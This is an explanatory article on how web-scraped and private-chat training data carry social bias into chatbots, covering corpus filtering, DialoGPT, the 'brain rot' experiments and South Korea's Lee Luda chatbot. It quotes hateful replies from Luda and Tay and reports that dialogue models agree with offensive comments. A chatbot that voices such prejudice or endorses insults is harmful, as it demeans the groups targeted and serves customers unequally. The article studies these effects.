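# Social bias from web-scraped training data in deployed chatbots

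## How web text becomes a customer-service chatbot

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers customers' questions, such as where a parcel is or why a card payment failed, in ordinary language. Many of these chatbots now run on a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Most companies rent or download the model from a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Meta and adapt it to their own products. The developer has trained it on a web-scraped corpus, a large body of text that software collects from public web pages.

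The web pages used for training include encyclopedias, newspapers and forum arguments, some of them from Reddit. Some of this text is hostile to particular groups, and a good deal more contains milder assumptions about who does which job. A chatbot can repeat both, and it can also work less well for customers whose way of writing barely appears in the training text. It is harder to establish whether a given bad answer comes from web text, because there are several stages of work between collecting the pages and deploying the chatbot, and each can add, hide or remove bias.

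### Bias, toxicity and harm

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a system portrays or treats people according to their social group. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of the field, put one version of this as an equation. Take prompts connected with group A and prompts connected with group B, run both through the model *f*, and give every response a score *S*. The model is fair on that score if the averages match:

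average of S(f(prompts for A)) = average of S(f(prompts for B))

They add that other definitions are also reasonable. Whether a chatbot passes depends heavily on the choice of the score *S*. A chatbot that is equally polite to everyone but gives one group less accurate answers would pass if *S* measured politeness and fail if it measured accuracy.

Toxicity is rude, hateful or threatening language. Researchers usually measure it with a classifier, a program that scores text. Google's Perspective API is a common choice. Toxicity overlaps with social bias, but either can occur alone. A chatbot that swears at every customer is toxic but not socially biased. A model that has the man work "as a car salesman" and the woman "as a nurse" (Yang and colleagues' example) is biased, but a toxicity classifier would probably not flag it because it contains no rude language.

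The harm differs as well. Researchers distinguish representational harm, where a system demeans a group in what it writes about them, from quality-of-service harm, where it works worse for some groups of users than for others. In a shop's chat window, worse service is probably the likelier problem, because an assistant that tracks parcels rarely describes ethnic groups but talks to members of all of them.

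### Crawling and filtering

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a non-profit foundation collects and gives away. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, describes starting with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and keeping 38.7 billion, about 15%. The developers first dropped pages whose addresses contained words on a blocklist, then pages that were very short, very long, repetitive or full of symbols, and then pages that a language classifier did not score as English with at least 0.65 confidence. The later steps mostly remove junk. The blocklist is the step most plainly aimed at offensive material, but it applies only to a page's address, not its text.

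Even a filter meant to remove junk text can affect social groups unequally. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that language tools misclassify African American English words such as "finna" as non-English more often than their standard equivalents. A language filter with that flaw would unintentionally reduce the amount of African American English in the corpus.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports and found eight approaches to filtering training data, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, human reviewers and "quality" filters that keep pages resembling a trusted collection. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of filtering for harmful content. They infer from the trend that developers have lost interest in cleaning the corpus and now rely on later training instead.

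They also checked whether quality filters remove toxic text as a by-product. One filter, which they trained to prefer pages that Reddit users had linked to, discarded 45% of the sentences in their sample. Yet 69% of the sentences that other tools had flagged as harmful survived it, so a harmful sentence was actually *more* likely to get through than an average one. (Filters that do target harmful text have a different cost: they remove mentions of some groups more than others.)

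### What the corpora contain

The use of Reddit links goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, not on the Reddit threads themselves. OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the collection, takes every outbound link with at least three upvotes. The votes were an easy substitute for human judgement, but they record only what forum members liked. Vanian (2020), in *Your favorite A.I. language tool is toxic*, reported that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had found articles in GPT-2's training text that users had shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit banned in June 2020 for breaking its hate speech rules. One of the researchers, Maarten Sap, warned businesses that using such models without precautions "can really backfire".

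Reddit has since begun licensing its posts and comments. In February 2024 it licensed its content to Google for $60 million a year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). In May 2024 OpenAI signed a deal that lets it train on Reddit's data and display Reddit content in its products, Fortune (2024) reported. By July 2026 the Google deal was near its end and Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access for AI, according to The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*. OpenAI's licence was still running that month, according to Quartz (2026).

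Reddit is meanwhile trying to stop AI companies from using its text without paying. In late October 2026 it announced tests of a site open only to logged-in users, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it (Vargas, 2026, *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*). The tests begin outside the United States (Bell, 2026, *Reddit will force users to log in as AI is killing search*). Reddit has also sued Anthropic, alleging that it scraped the site to train its chatbot Claude. A federal judge sent that case back to a California state court in March 2026. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) notes that this settled where the case will be argued, not who is right. These events show that Reddit text is valuable to AI developers, but not how much of it went into any current chatbot or how it was filtered first.

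Better numbers exist for the open corpora. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, sampled a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a long prompt, to separate pages that promote something harmful ("toxic") from pages that merely discuss it ("topical"). The shares of pages labeled toxic were as follows.

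| Corpus | All toxic pages | Hate and violence | Ideological harm | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Pages about illegal activity and self-harm make up the rest. The hate figures are small, though 0.3% of a billion pages is three million pages. They are also rough estimates. In a test on 491 pages labelled by human experts, the classifier found only 61% of the pages that promoted hate or violence, and 27% of the pages it put in that category did not belong there. News reports of hateful acts caused much of the confusion.

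These shares cover only toxic text, but a model can also learn stereotypes from sentences that no toxicity classifier would flag. Yang and colleagues mention an English-German corpus in which "der Ingenieur", the masculine form of "engineer", is 75 times as common as the feminine "die Ingenieurin".

### How counts become probabilities

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model reads a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program compares these probabilities with the word or fragment that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that word or fragment more probable. It repeats this with the next stretch of text, many billions of times.

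Suppose the corpus holds 1,000 sentences that begin with a mention of group A, and 60 of them continue with a hostile word. Of 1,000 similar sentences about group B, 10 do. If the model gives the hostile word probability *p* after group A, its average penalty over those sentences is

−0.06 ln(p) − 0.94 ln(1 − p)

and this is smallest when *p* is exactly 0.06. Training therefore pushes the model towards 6% for group A and, by the same arithmetic, towards 1% for group B. Nobody has told the model anything about either group. One measure in Yang and colleagues' survey takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which is zero when the groups fare alike. Here the ratio is six and the logarithm about 1.8.

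Real models only approximate such figures, because they pool what they learn from similar sentences and their training data rarely contains the same opening a thousand times. This matters most for groups that the corpus seldom mentions, because a couple of hostile pages can greatly shift an estimate based on twenty sentences instead of a thousand. Scarcity also hurts users, because a model trained on little text in a dialect predicts it poorly and is more likely to misread customers who write in it.

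How the program chooses words from their probabilities can change the bias in its output again. If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, the hostile word follows group A about 6% of the time. If it always picks the most likely word, a continuation with a 6% probability usually won't appear, but a 75-to-1 preference for the male engineer will produce a male engineer every time.

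Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Mendu and colleagues gave 10,376 openings from web pages to six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. The text stayed toxic 76% of the time when the opening was toxic and became toxic about 12% of the time when it was not. They cut the openings at the point most likely to elicit harmful text, so an ordinary customer would see much lower rates. The result is still good evidence that toxic patterns remain in the weights, at least in these fairly small models.

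### From base model to support agent

Companies seldom let customers use a base model directly. The developer first trains it further, on sample conversations with good answers and then on ratings of competing answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful replies. This post-training makes some outputs much less likely, but it doesn't erase what the model learned from web text. A bias can therefore disappear from answers to the questions that raters thought to ask and persist elsewhere. The raters' preferences can also introduce a bias that the web text didn't have.

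A company that wants a support agent may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset such as its own past support conversations. If staff gave curt replies to customers with shaky English, a model trained on those conversations may do the same. Conversation data can cause harm even without web-scraped text, as Microsoft found in 2016 with Tay, an experimental chatbot that learned from its online exchanges with the public. Some users fed it offensive remarks, and according to Vanian, it soon produced racist text of its own.

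Often the company skips fine-tuning and only writes instructions telling the assistant to, for example, answer briefly, discuss only shoes, and pass refund disputes to a person. The software places these instructions before every customer's message. They don't change the model's weights, but they can suppress a bias by keeping the conversation narrow, or add one by, for instance, telling the assistant to treat certain delivery areas with suspicion.

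Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the software looks up documents (help pages, product reviews, sometimes the open web) and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Good help pages make the model less likely to rely on what it learned in pretraining. But search results can also be biased. Yang and colleagues give the example of a query for "successful leaders" that favours documents about men. Retrieval also allows a Reddit post to shape a ChatGPT answer even if the model was not trained on that post, because OpenAI has the right to display Reddit content.

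Finally, a filter may check the answer, and often the customer's message too, and block what it judges harmful. Mendu and colleagues tested two such filters on 1,680 short texts, 522 of which were toxic. Perspective API caught 55% of the toxic texts. Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta, caught 81%, but 44% of the texts it flagged were harmless. Yang and colleagues point out that classifiers can mistake dialect or slang for aggression, so the errors may affect some groups of customers more than others. A filter can keep a model's insult from reaching the customer, but it can also turn away a customer who did nothing wrong.

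### Where a biased answer can come from

When a finished chatbot gives a biased answer, the cause may lie in any of four places:

1. The base model's weights, which hold the patterns of the web-scraped corpus.
2. The fine-tuning data, meaning the company's own conversations and also the examples and ratings from the developer's post-training.
3. The retrieved pages, which reach the model only as it answers. (A company's written instructions take the same route.)
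4. The safety layer, meaning the filter that blocks messages or answers.

Bias in a reply can come from the base model, its later training, retrieval or the filter, and more than one can be at fault at once. The clearest way to separate them is to change one while holding the others fixed, by asking the base model and the finished model the same question, switching retrieval off, or reading the answer before it is filtered. A company that hosts its own model can run most of these tests, and the model's developer can run all of them. Outsiders testing a live shop assistant usually see only the customer's question and the final reply, so they have to infer the source. A reply that repeats a forum post nearly word for word suggests retrieval, and an identical canned refusal to every message in one dialect suggests the filter, but a slightly worse answer could come from any of the four.

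## Dialogue models trained on Reddit threads

In November 2019, Microsoft released DialoGPT, a research model built for open-ended chat rather than customer service. Its conversational training data came entirely from Reddit, so its behaviour is easier to trace to forum text than that of most chatbots.

### DialoGPT

For *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 further on Reddit comments from 2005 to 2017. They treated each chain of replies, from the start of a thread to the chain's last comment, as one conversation. They dropped replies that contained phrases from a large blocklist and left out many subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that were likely to contain offensive material. About 147 million conversations remained, totaling 1.8 billion words.

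Crowd workers who compared replies from the mid-sized version of DialoGPT with replies from real Reddit users found the model's more relevant 45% of the time and the humans' 47%. They also preferred DialoGPT's replies by a wide margin to those of PersonalityChat, an older Microsoft model trained on Twitter data. Microsoft had already put PersonalityChat into production as a service on Azure, its cloud platform, so models trained on social-media conversations were in commercial use before DialoGPT.

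Microsoft published DialoGPT's weights but withheld the generation code, which picks words from the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues cited "occasional toxic outputs" as the reason and offered an invitation-only demonstration with toxicity controls instead. By January 2020, however, Microsoft was listing other people's generation scripts on the project's code page, and by March anyone could run the model with a few lines of code from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. On the project's main page, Microsoft describes the training conversations as "occasionally trollish" and noisier than the encyclopedia and news text used to train earlier models.

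### How a model learns when to agree

Zhang and colleagues warned that DialoGPT might tend to agree with biased or offensive statements. The risk follows from how they trained it. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to a whole reply by multiplying the probabilities of its words:

p(reply | conversation) = p(word 1 | conversation) × p(word 2 | conversation, word 1) × …

Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the replies that Reddit users wrote. If users answer "Exactly" more often after an insult than after a harmless remark, the model will also give "Exactly" a higher probability after insults. A blocklist of offensive words can't prevent this, because "Exactly" is offensive only as a reply to something offensive.

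Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, tested how dialogue models reply to Reddit threads, including offensive ones. They collected 2,000 threads from 2019, half of them from subreddits known for toxicity. They picked 1,000 threads at random and the other 1,000 because a classifier had flagged the last comment as offensive. DialoGPT and GPT-3, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, then each added a reply to every thread. The threads and replies make up the ToxiChat dataset.

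Five crowd workers read each thread. For every comment and reply, they judged whether it was offensive, whom it offended, and whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards each earlier comment. Baheti and colleagues counted a reply as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of the five workers said so. The workers often differed, especially about agreement, for which Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.22 (1 is perfect consistency and 0 is chance). Still, the combined labels closely matched those of a careful in-house annotator on a check of 40 threads.

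Reddit users agreed with offensive comments in 42% of their replies to them, and with harmless comments in 13%. Baheti and colleagues then ran classifiers over five million more threads and found that agreement was about three times as common in replies to offensive comments throughout the six months they covered. The gap was smaller for both models, which were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one.

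The 42% is a share of replies, not of readers, and Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it. Suppose that 1,000 people read one, and 100 of them approve. If 10 of those 100 reply in agreement, and 15 of the other 900 reply to object, then 40% of the replies agree, although 90% of the readers disapproved. Because the 885 who disapproved without replying leave nothing in the training data, a model that copied Reddit's replies perfectly would still misrepresent what Reddit's users think.

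DialoGPT's tendency probably comes from Reddit, the only source of its dialogue training data. But Baheti and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained on another kind of conversation, and GPT-3 showed the same tendency without any special training on Reddit threads. GPT-3's result is hard to interpret because its prompt described the text as a conversation between people on Reddit, which may have been enough to produce Reddit-like replies.

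DialoGPT's blocklist reduced swearing. About 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% for GPT-3 and 66% for Reddit users. DialoGPT also produced fewer offensive replies, 179 out of 2,000 compared with 389 for GPT-3. Most of DialoGPT's offensive replies were insults without profanity, and a smaller number were offensive only because they agreed with something offensive.

The models' offensive replies mostly attacked individuals, so much of their offensiveness is rudeness rather than social bias. Reddit users' offensive replies attacked both individuals and groups, including women, feminists, Christians and LGBTQ people. Women were the main group that the models also attacked, and those replies do look like social bias.

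### Teaching the model not to agree

Baheti and colleagues also tried to repair DialoGPT. They fine-tuned it on Reddit replies that their classifiers had identified as both harmless and neutral towards the previous comment. In a second approach, they trained it on mixed replies, each labelled by type, and set the label to "safe" and "neutral" whenever the model answered. They had to leave disagreement out because they found only about 10,000 replies that clearly disagreed. The repaired models therefore learned to sidestep insults but were not trained to object to them.

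For comparison, the study included Blender, a Facebook chatbot trained first on 1.5 billion Reddit threads and then on about 5,000 polite conversations between crowd workers. Two people judged the replies to 250 offensive threads, and a third resolved their disagreements.

| Model | Agreed | Disagreed | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% | 7.2% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned on harmless, neutral replies | 17.2% | 8.4% | 18.4% |
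| DialoGPT, with markers | 21.6% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Blender | 26.0% | 14.4% | 13.6% |

The first approach cut agreement by 19% and offensive replies by 29%, while the markers hardly helped. Even with the first approach, nearly one reply in five was still offensive.

Of the four models, Blender should most concern a customer-service company. Its polite conversations made it the least offensive but also the most likely to agree, often with openings such as "I know right?" In a separate test scored by classifiers, fine-tuning DialoGPT only on harmless replies, without requiring them to be neutral, also raised its rate of agreement, from 14% to 18%. This second result is less certain because the agreement classifier was fairly weak. Companies want support agents to sound sympathetic, which could have the same effect. A customer who complains about immigrants at the delivery depot could then get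 a warm reply that no toxicity filter would flag. This is only a guess, because Baheti and colleagues didn't test support chatbots.

### Measuring bias against groups

*RedditBias* (Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) measures social bias more directly than tests of whether a model agrees with insults. It uses real Reddit conversations that annotators labelled by hand for bias concerning religion, race, gender and sexuality. The test relies on perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. If a model assigns a higher probability to a hostile sentence about Muslims than to the same sentence about Christians, it has a bias that may never appear in a small sample of its replies.

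Barikeri and colleagues found religious bias in DialoGPT. They also adapted four existing methods for reducing bias and tested how each affected the model's ability to write replies and keep track of what a user has asked for. Some of the methods removed the religious bias without making the model worse at either task. This is encouraging for companies, whose support chatbots need to keep track of customers' requests as well as be fair.

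Unlike these two studies, *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) compared models trained on different communities' text. It fine-tuned copies of one model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, on social-media text from six online communities. Each copy then continued prompts that mentioned different demographic groups, and classifiers scored the continuations for sentiment and toxicity. The copies differed in which groups' continuations scored worse and by how much. Since all the copies started from the same weights, the differences most likely come from the communities' text.

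GPT-Neo was already biased before fine-tuning, so a community's text can explain only the change from that starting point. The classifiers are also a problem because they can score a sympathetic description of discrimination against a group as negative and a politely worded sneer as positive. The comparison is enough to show that fine-tuning on a community's text can shift a model's bias, but ranking the six communities by it would be rash.

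Churina and Jaidka (2024) fine-tuned a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on political posts from Reddit and Twitter. People had labelled the posts for incivility, whether they gave reasons, and whether they engaged with other users. The version trained on Reddit posts alone scored highest for quality of discussion, while toxicity persisted in the version trained on noisier text from both sites. Instructions in the prompt reduced personal attacks but had little other effect. The risk of training on Reddit therefore depends greatly on which posts are chosen. However, Churina and Jaidka measured tone and argument, not bias against particular groups.

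### The "brain rot" experiments

More recently, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether social-media text can damage models that have already had careful post-training. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, they further trained copies of four small open chat models from the Llama and Qwen families on posts from Twitter (now X). Some copies got "junk" posts and others control posts. All of them then had a short round of instruction training on 5,000 examples.

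Xing and colleagues defined junk in two ways. By the first definition, a junk post has fewer than 30 tokens (words or word fragments) and a total of more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while a control post has over 100 tokens and no engagement at all. For the second they had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, sort posts by content and put clickbait, conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims with the junk. The first definition produced the larger effects. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, on scales from 0 to 100:

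| Test | No Twitter posts | Control posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy on a personality test | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

Junk posts clearly did more damage than control posts. On the science questions, the models trained on junk often answered without reasoning first. But the psychopathy score also rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on long posts that nobody had liked or shared, so about half of the total rise has nothing to do with virality. Xing and colleagues point out that training a finished chat model on almost any data can weaken its earlier safety training.

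The first definition combined shortness and popularity, and each was also tested alone. Choosing posts only by shortness raised the risk of following harmful instructions by 29 points, while choosing them only by popularity raised it by 6. The safety damage therefore seems to come mainly from short fragments of text. These results don't show that hostile or prejudiced posts made the models hostile or prejudiced.

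Instruction training repaired some of the damage. Xing and colleagues increased it from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which contained almost five times as much text as the junk data. The best repaired models still trailed the original by 17 points on the science questions, 9 on long texts and 17 on harmful instructions. Further training on ordinary web pages helped less. Several rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini reduced skipped reasoning to about its normal level, but a company using this method would need a second, stronger model to check the first.

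None of the tests in this study measured social bias. The personality test comes closest, but it concerns how the model would act in everyday situations, and a high psychopathy score does not show whether the model gives women or Muslims worse answers than anyone else. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026), which reused the brain-rot data to test a method for picking good training examples, did not measure social bias either. The method selected a set that was 88% clean from a pool that was 90% junk, and a model trained on that set predicted clean text much better. The follow-up tests covered word prediction, long texts and science questions.

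### Taking Reddit out

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared social bias in models with a billion parameters (adjustable weights) that other researchers had trained on different mixtures of text, including one mixture with its Reddit portion removed. They used two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which contain paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so 50% is neutral.

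When Reddit was removed from the training data, the gender scores moved closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The race scores rose on one benchmark and fell on the other. Bias about physical appearance rose on CrowS-Pairs and bias about religion rose on StereoSet, but this happened whichever source was removed, so these increases can't be specific to Reddit. Removing Reddit didn't lower most of the scores, as it should have if Reddit were the main source of stereotypes in these models.

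Some of these changes may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues separately compared ten smaller models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by about 4 percentage points, and their scores for physical appearance varied by 19. A single training run without Reddit therefore provides little evidence about any one kind of bias.

The evidence linking bias to the corpus as a whole is stronger. Yahia and colleagues counted how often the words in each test sentence occur together in samples of the models' training text. Where the stereotyped pairing was more common in the text, the models tended to favour it, even after allowing for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation appeared within the first 2,000 steps of training, while the models were still learning basic English. This implies that models pick up stereotypes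 from the whole corpus as they learn ordinary language, and that a developer can't avoid them by dropping one notorious website.

Post-training did not remove these biases either. In OLMo 2, an open model with published snapshots from every stage, the overall scores stayed roughly level from early pretraining to the finished chat model. Yahia and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of three models by measuring the average gap in probability between stereotyped and opposite sentences. For stereotypes about professions, the gap grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2. For race, it shrank slightly in all three. Copying internal signals from a base model into its chat version restored the stereotyped preference about as well as using the chat version's own signals, which suggests that post-training left the underlying mechanism mostly intact.

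All of this concerns preferences between ready-made sentences. Yahia and colleagues considered a test with written answers, but the early snapshots often couldn't produce a valid answer. A finished chatbot could keep a preference for stereotyped sentences and still almost never write one to a customer.

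## Lee Luda and the use of real conversations as training data

Companies often train chatbots on logs of real conversations instead of forum threads. Logs suit the job better because they show how customers or staff talk, and private chats are usually less combative than Reddit arguments. But logs can still contain prejudice, as South Koreans discovered in the winter of 2020–21 from Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, developed Luda as a companion for small talk, not as a customer-service agent. It trained Luda on private messages, mostly between couples, rather than on conversations scraped from the web.

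### How Luda chose its replies

Scatter Lab had collected the messages through two earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love. In *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, Oh (2025) explains that Science of Love users uploaded a chat log from KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging app, and paid about $4.50 to learn whether the other person had romantic feelings for them. The app based its answer on signs such as response times and who texted first. The other person had no way of knowing about the upload.

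According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, a summary of the privacy regulator's findings, Scatter Lab trained its models on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users. It also filled a database of possible replies with 100 million messages from women in their twenties. For each reply, Luda sent one of these stored messages instead of composing a new one.

Yoon (2023), in *이루다 Overview*, a set of slides from Hanyang University (이루다 is Luda's Korean name), describes how the software made its choice. Scatter Lab first trained a language model on chat logs alone, by having it fill in hidden words and judge whether sentences were in the right order. The system used this model to turn text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It compared two vectors *u* and *v* by their cosine similarity,

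u·v / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This comparison produced a shortlist of stored messages. A second model then scored how well each candidate fitted the recent conversation, and the user received the winner.

Scatter Lab tuned the second model on replies with "SSA" labels. In chatbot research, these labels usually record whether a reply is sensible and specific, and a hateful reply can be both. The company had also removed duplicates, low-quality messages and messages that didn't suit the persona from the database. Oh gives military service and professional work as examples of topics the company filtered out. This cleaning made Luda a more believable student, but a message disparaging lesbians could easily pass it.

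### What Luda said and how Scatter Lab answered

Scatter Lab launched Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The Korea Times (2021) reported that more than 750,000 people used it within three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. The first controversy was about users' behaviour. By 30 December, people on Arca.live, a male-dominated forum, were discussing how to draw Luda into sexual conversations. On 8 January, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, responded that the company had fully expected such misuse and that keywords could not block every inappropriate conversation, according to the business daily Asia Economy.

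Users then began to report hateful replies. Luda told one user that it "really hates" lesbians and answered a question about trans people with "Yuck, I really hate them", according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021). It also used a racial slur for Black people. Asia Economy's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)* reports that Luda called subway seats for pregnant women "disgusting" and, when a user asked about being disabled, replied that disabled people had no choice but to die. Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the web company Daum, publicly called for Scatter Lab to suspend the service.

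Scatter Lab did so on 11 January. It apologised for the "discriminatory remarks against minorities" and said they did not reflect the company's thinking, as Input's *South Korean chatbot Lee Luda killed off for spewing hate* reported. That Friday it promised to discard both the database and the trained algorithms, according to The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021).

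### Where the prejudice came from

One explanation is that the users were to blame. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* describes Luda as "effectively hijacked". Kim likewise compared Luda to a young child that had yet to learn what was disrespectful. Oh rejects this account because Luda, unlike Microsoft's Tay, did not learn from conversations after its release. Users could steer it towards a subject, but they could not add new replies to the database.

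The remaining possible sources of the offensive replies are the stored messages and the models that chose among them. Some of the worst replies may have been harmless when first written. A woman could have written "Yuck, I really hate them" to her boyfriend about cockroaches. If so, the message became hate speech only when the selection model matched it to a question about trans people. The model may have learned that match from prejudiced conversations in the logs, or it may have learned only that strong dislike is a plausible answer to "What do you think of them?" The racial slur is harder to explain this way because the word itself identifies its target. Since Luda could only send stored messages, somebody had almost certainly typed that slur in a private chat.

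Scatter Lab has not disclosed how much hateful text the logs contained. Oh thinks a biased corpus is the more likely explanation, but doubts that couples' conversations are full of hatred towards gay people. The corpus could still be the explanation even if hateful messages were rare. If one message in 100,000 were hateful, a database of 100 million would contain a thousand of them, and the software was designed to find the message that best fitted the question.

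The reported remarks are not evidence of how often Luda produced hateful replies, because users chose which ones to share. Oh cites a count of 80 million conversations within days of the launch, so even a very low failure rate would have produced many examples.

The couples' messages may also have affected how Luda portrayed women. Oh argues that Luda's replies to sexual remarks reflected a role that young women play with romantic partners. This is plausible, since Luda could answer a stranger's harassment with an affectionate message originally written to a boyfriend. Without the logs, nobody outside the company can check how much of this portrayal came from the messages and how much from Scatter Lab's choice of persona.

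### What the regulator decided

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January 2021. On 28 April it ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of the country's privacy law. This was its first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. The total consisted of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won administrative fine, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

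The commission ruled against Scatter Lab mainly over consent. The privacy policies of the two apps listed "new service development" as a use of customers' data, and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement (Park, 2021, *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*). The commission held that users could not have foreseen from those words that a chatbot would use their private messages, or that other people might see them. It also found that Scatter Lab had trained its models without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses.

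In a further violation, Scatter Lab had posted 1,431 KakaoTalk messages along with models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The messages included 22 names without surnames and 34 place names. Future of Privacy Forum also mentions accusations that the company had collected data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

These findings confirm where Luda's replies came from, but they don't concern prejudice. Chae's *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages* (2021) reported in January that the authorities were examining the use of personal data and that no investigation of the remarks was known. Oh notes that South Korea has no comprehensive anti-discrimination law. If Scatter Lab had obtained proper consent and removed the personal details, Luda could probably have made the same remarks without any penalty from this regulator. A class action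 by users also concerns personal data. A Seoul court gave judgment in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

### What changed for the relaunch

Luda 2.0 officially launched on 27 October 2022 with a new model, Luda Gen 1, which writes its own sentences, as most current chatbots do. Yoon gives its size as 2.3 billion parameters, compared with 130 million for the earlier model, which selected replies. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that Scatter Lab also replaced personal information in the training data with pseudonyms and introduced a system to detect and penalise abusive users.

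The switch addressed privacy more directly than prejudice. Luda no longer sent strangers messages copied from somebody's private chat, although a model that writes its own text can still reproduce phrases from its training data. Prejudice may be harder to remove from the new design because, as Yoon points out, a developer can delete a bad reply from a database, but a generative model needs further training for safety. Yoon's slides still list ten billion KakaoTalk messages from Science of Love as the project's Korean data, so the company apparently kept relying on such logs despite its promise to discard its database.

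Scatter Lab checked a random sample of the new model's replies and rated 99.56% of them safe, above its target of 99%. At that rate, a user who received 300 replies in a day could expect about one unsafe reply. Lee reports no equivalent figure for the first version, so the improvement cannot be measured.

### Unequal treatment in customer service

Support transcripts should contain fewer slurs than private chats because staff write on behalf of their employer, but staff can still treat customers unequally without insulting anyone. In *Racial Bias in Customer Service*, Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann (2022) looked for unequal treatment in responses to more than 57,000 complaints that customers sent to major US airlines on Twitter. Human employees, not chatbots, wrote the replies.

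The complaints dated from September 2014 to May 2015 and went to seven airlines, according to Mantica, in *Racial discrimination of airline customers on Twitter*. The researchers used facial-recognition software to infer each customer's race from the profile picture, then compared the chances of getting an answer. Rui (2024), in *Racial bias in customer service*, a blog post about the study, gives these average reply rates:

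| Customer's inferred race | Complaints answered |
|---|---|
| White | 49.5% |
| Asian | 50.07% |
| Black | 44.78% |

The researchers found that Black customers were 12% less likely to receive an answer than otherwise similar white customers. They found no significant difference for Asian or Hispanic customers.

Black customers may have written about different problems, or in a way that staff found harder to answer. To test this, the researchers looked at customers whose pictures did not reveal their race, and inferred it using machine-learning models trained on each user's last 2,000 tweets. The gap disappeared among these customers, which is good evidence that employees were reacting to the pictures rather than the text. Facial recognition makes mistakes, but random errors in sorting customers would usually make a real gap look smaller.

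The study measured whether staff replied but not how they worded their replies. Evidence on wording comes from other kinds of service. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2017), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 local public offices in the United States. Emails signed with a Black-sounding name were almost 4 percentage points less likely to get an answer, and the answers they got were less often cordial.

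Feldberg and Kim ran a similar experiment, emailing about 6,000 US hotels from 12 invented accounts to ask for restaurant tips. Staff replied more often to people with typically white names, according to an extract in Sovern's *Report that Racial Bias Widespread in Customer Service*. The researchers argue in Behavioral Scientist's *Racism in Customer Service* that the quality of an answer matters as well as whether one arrives. Some employees only sent a link to Google, while a few recommended tens of restaurants with their own comments.

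### How a model could learn the difference from polite replies

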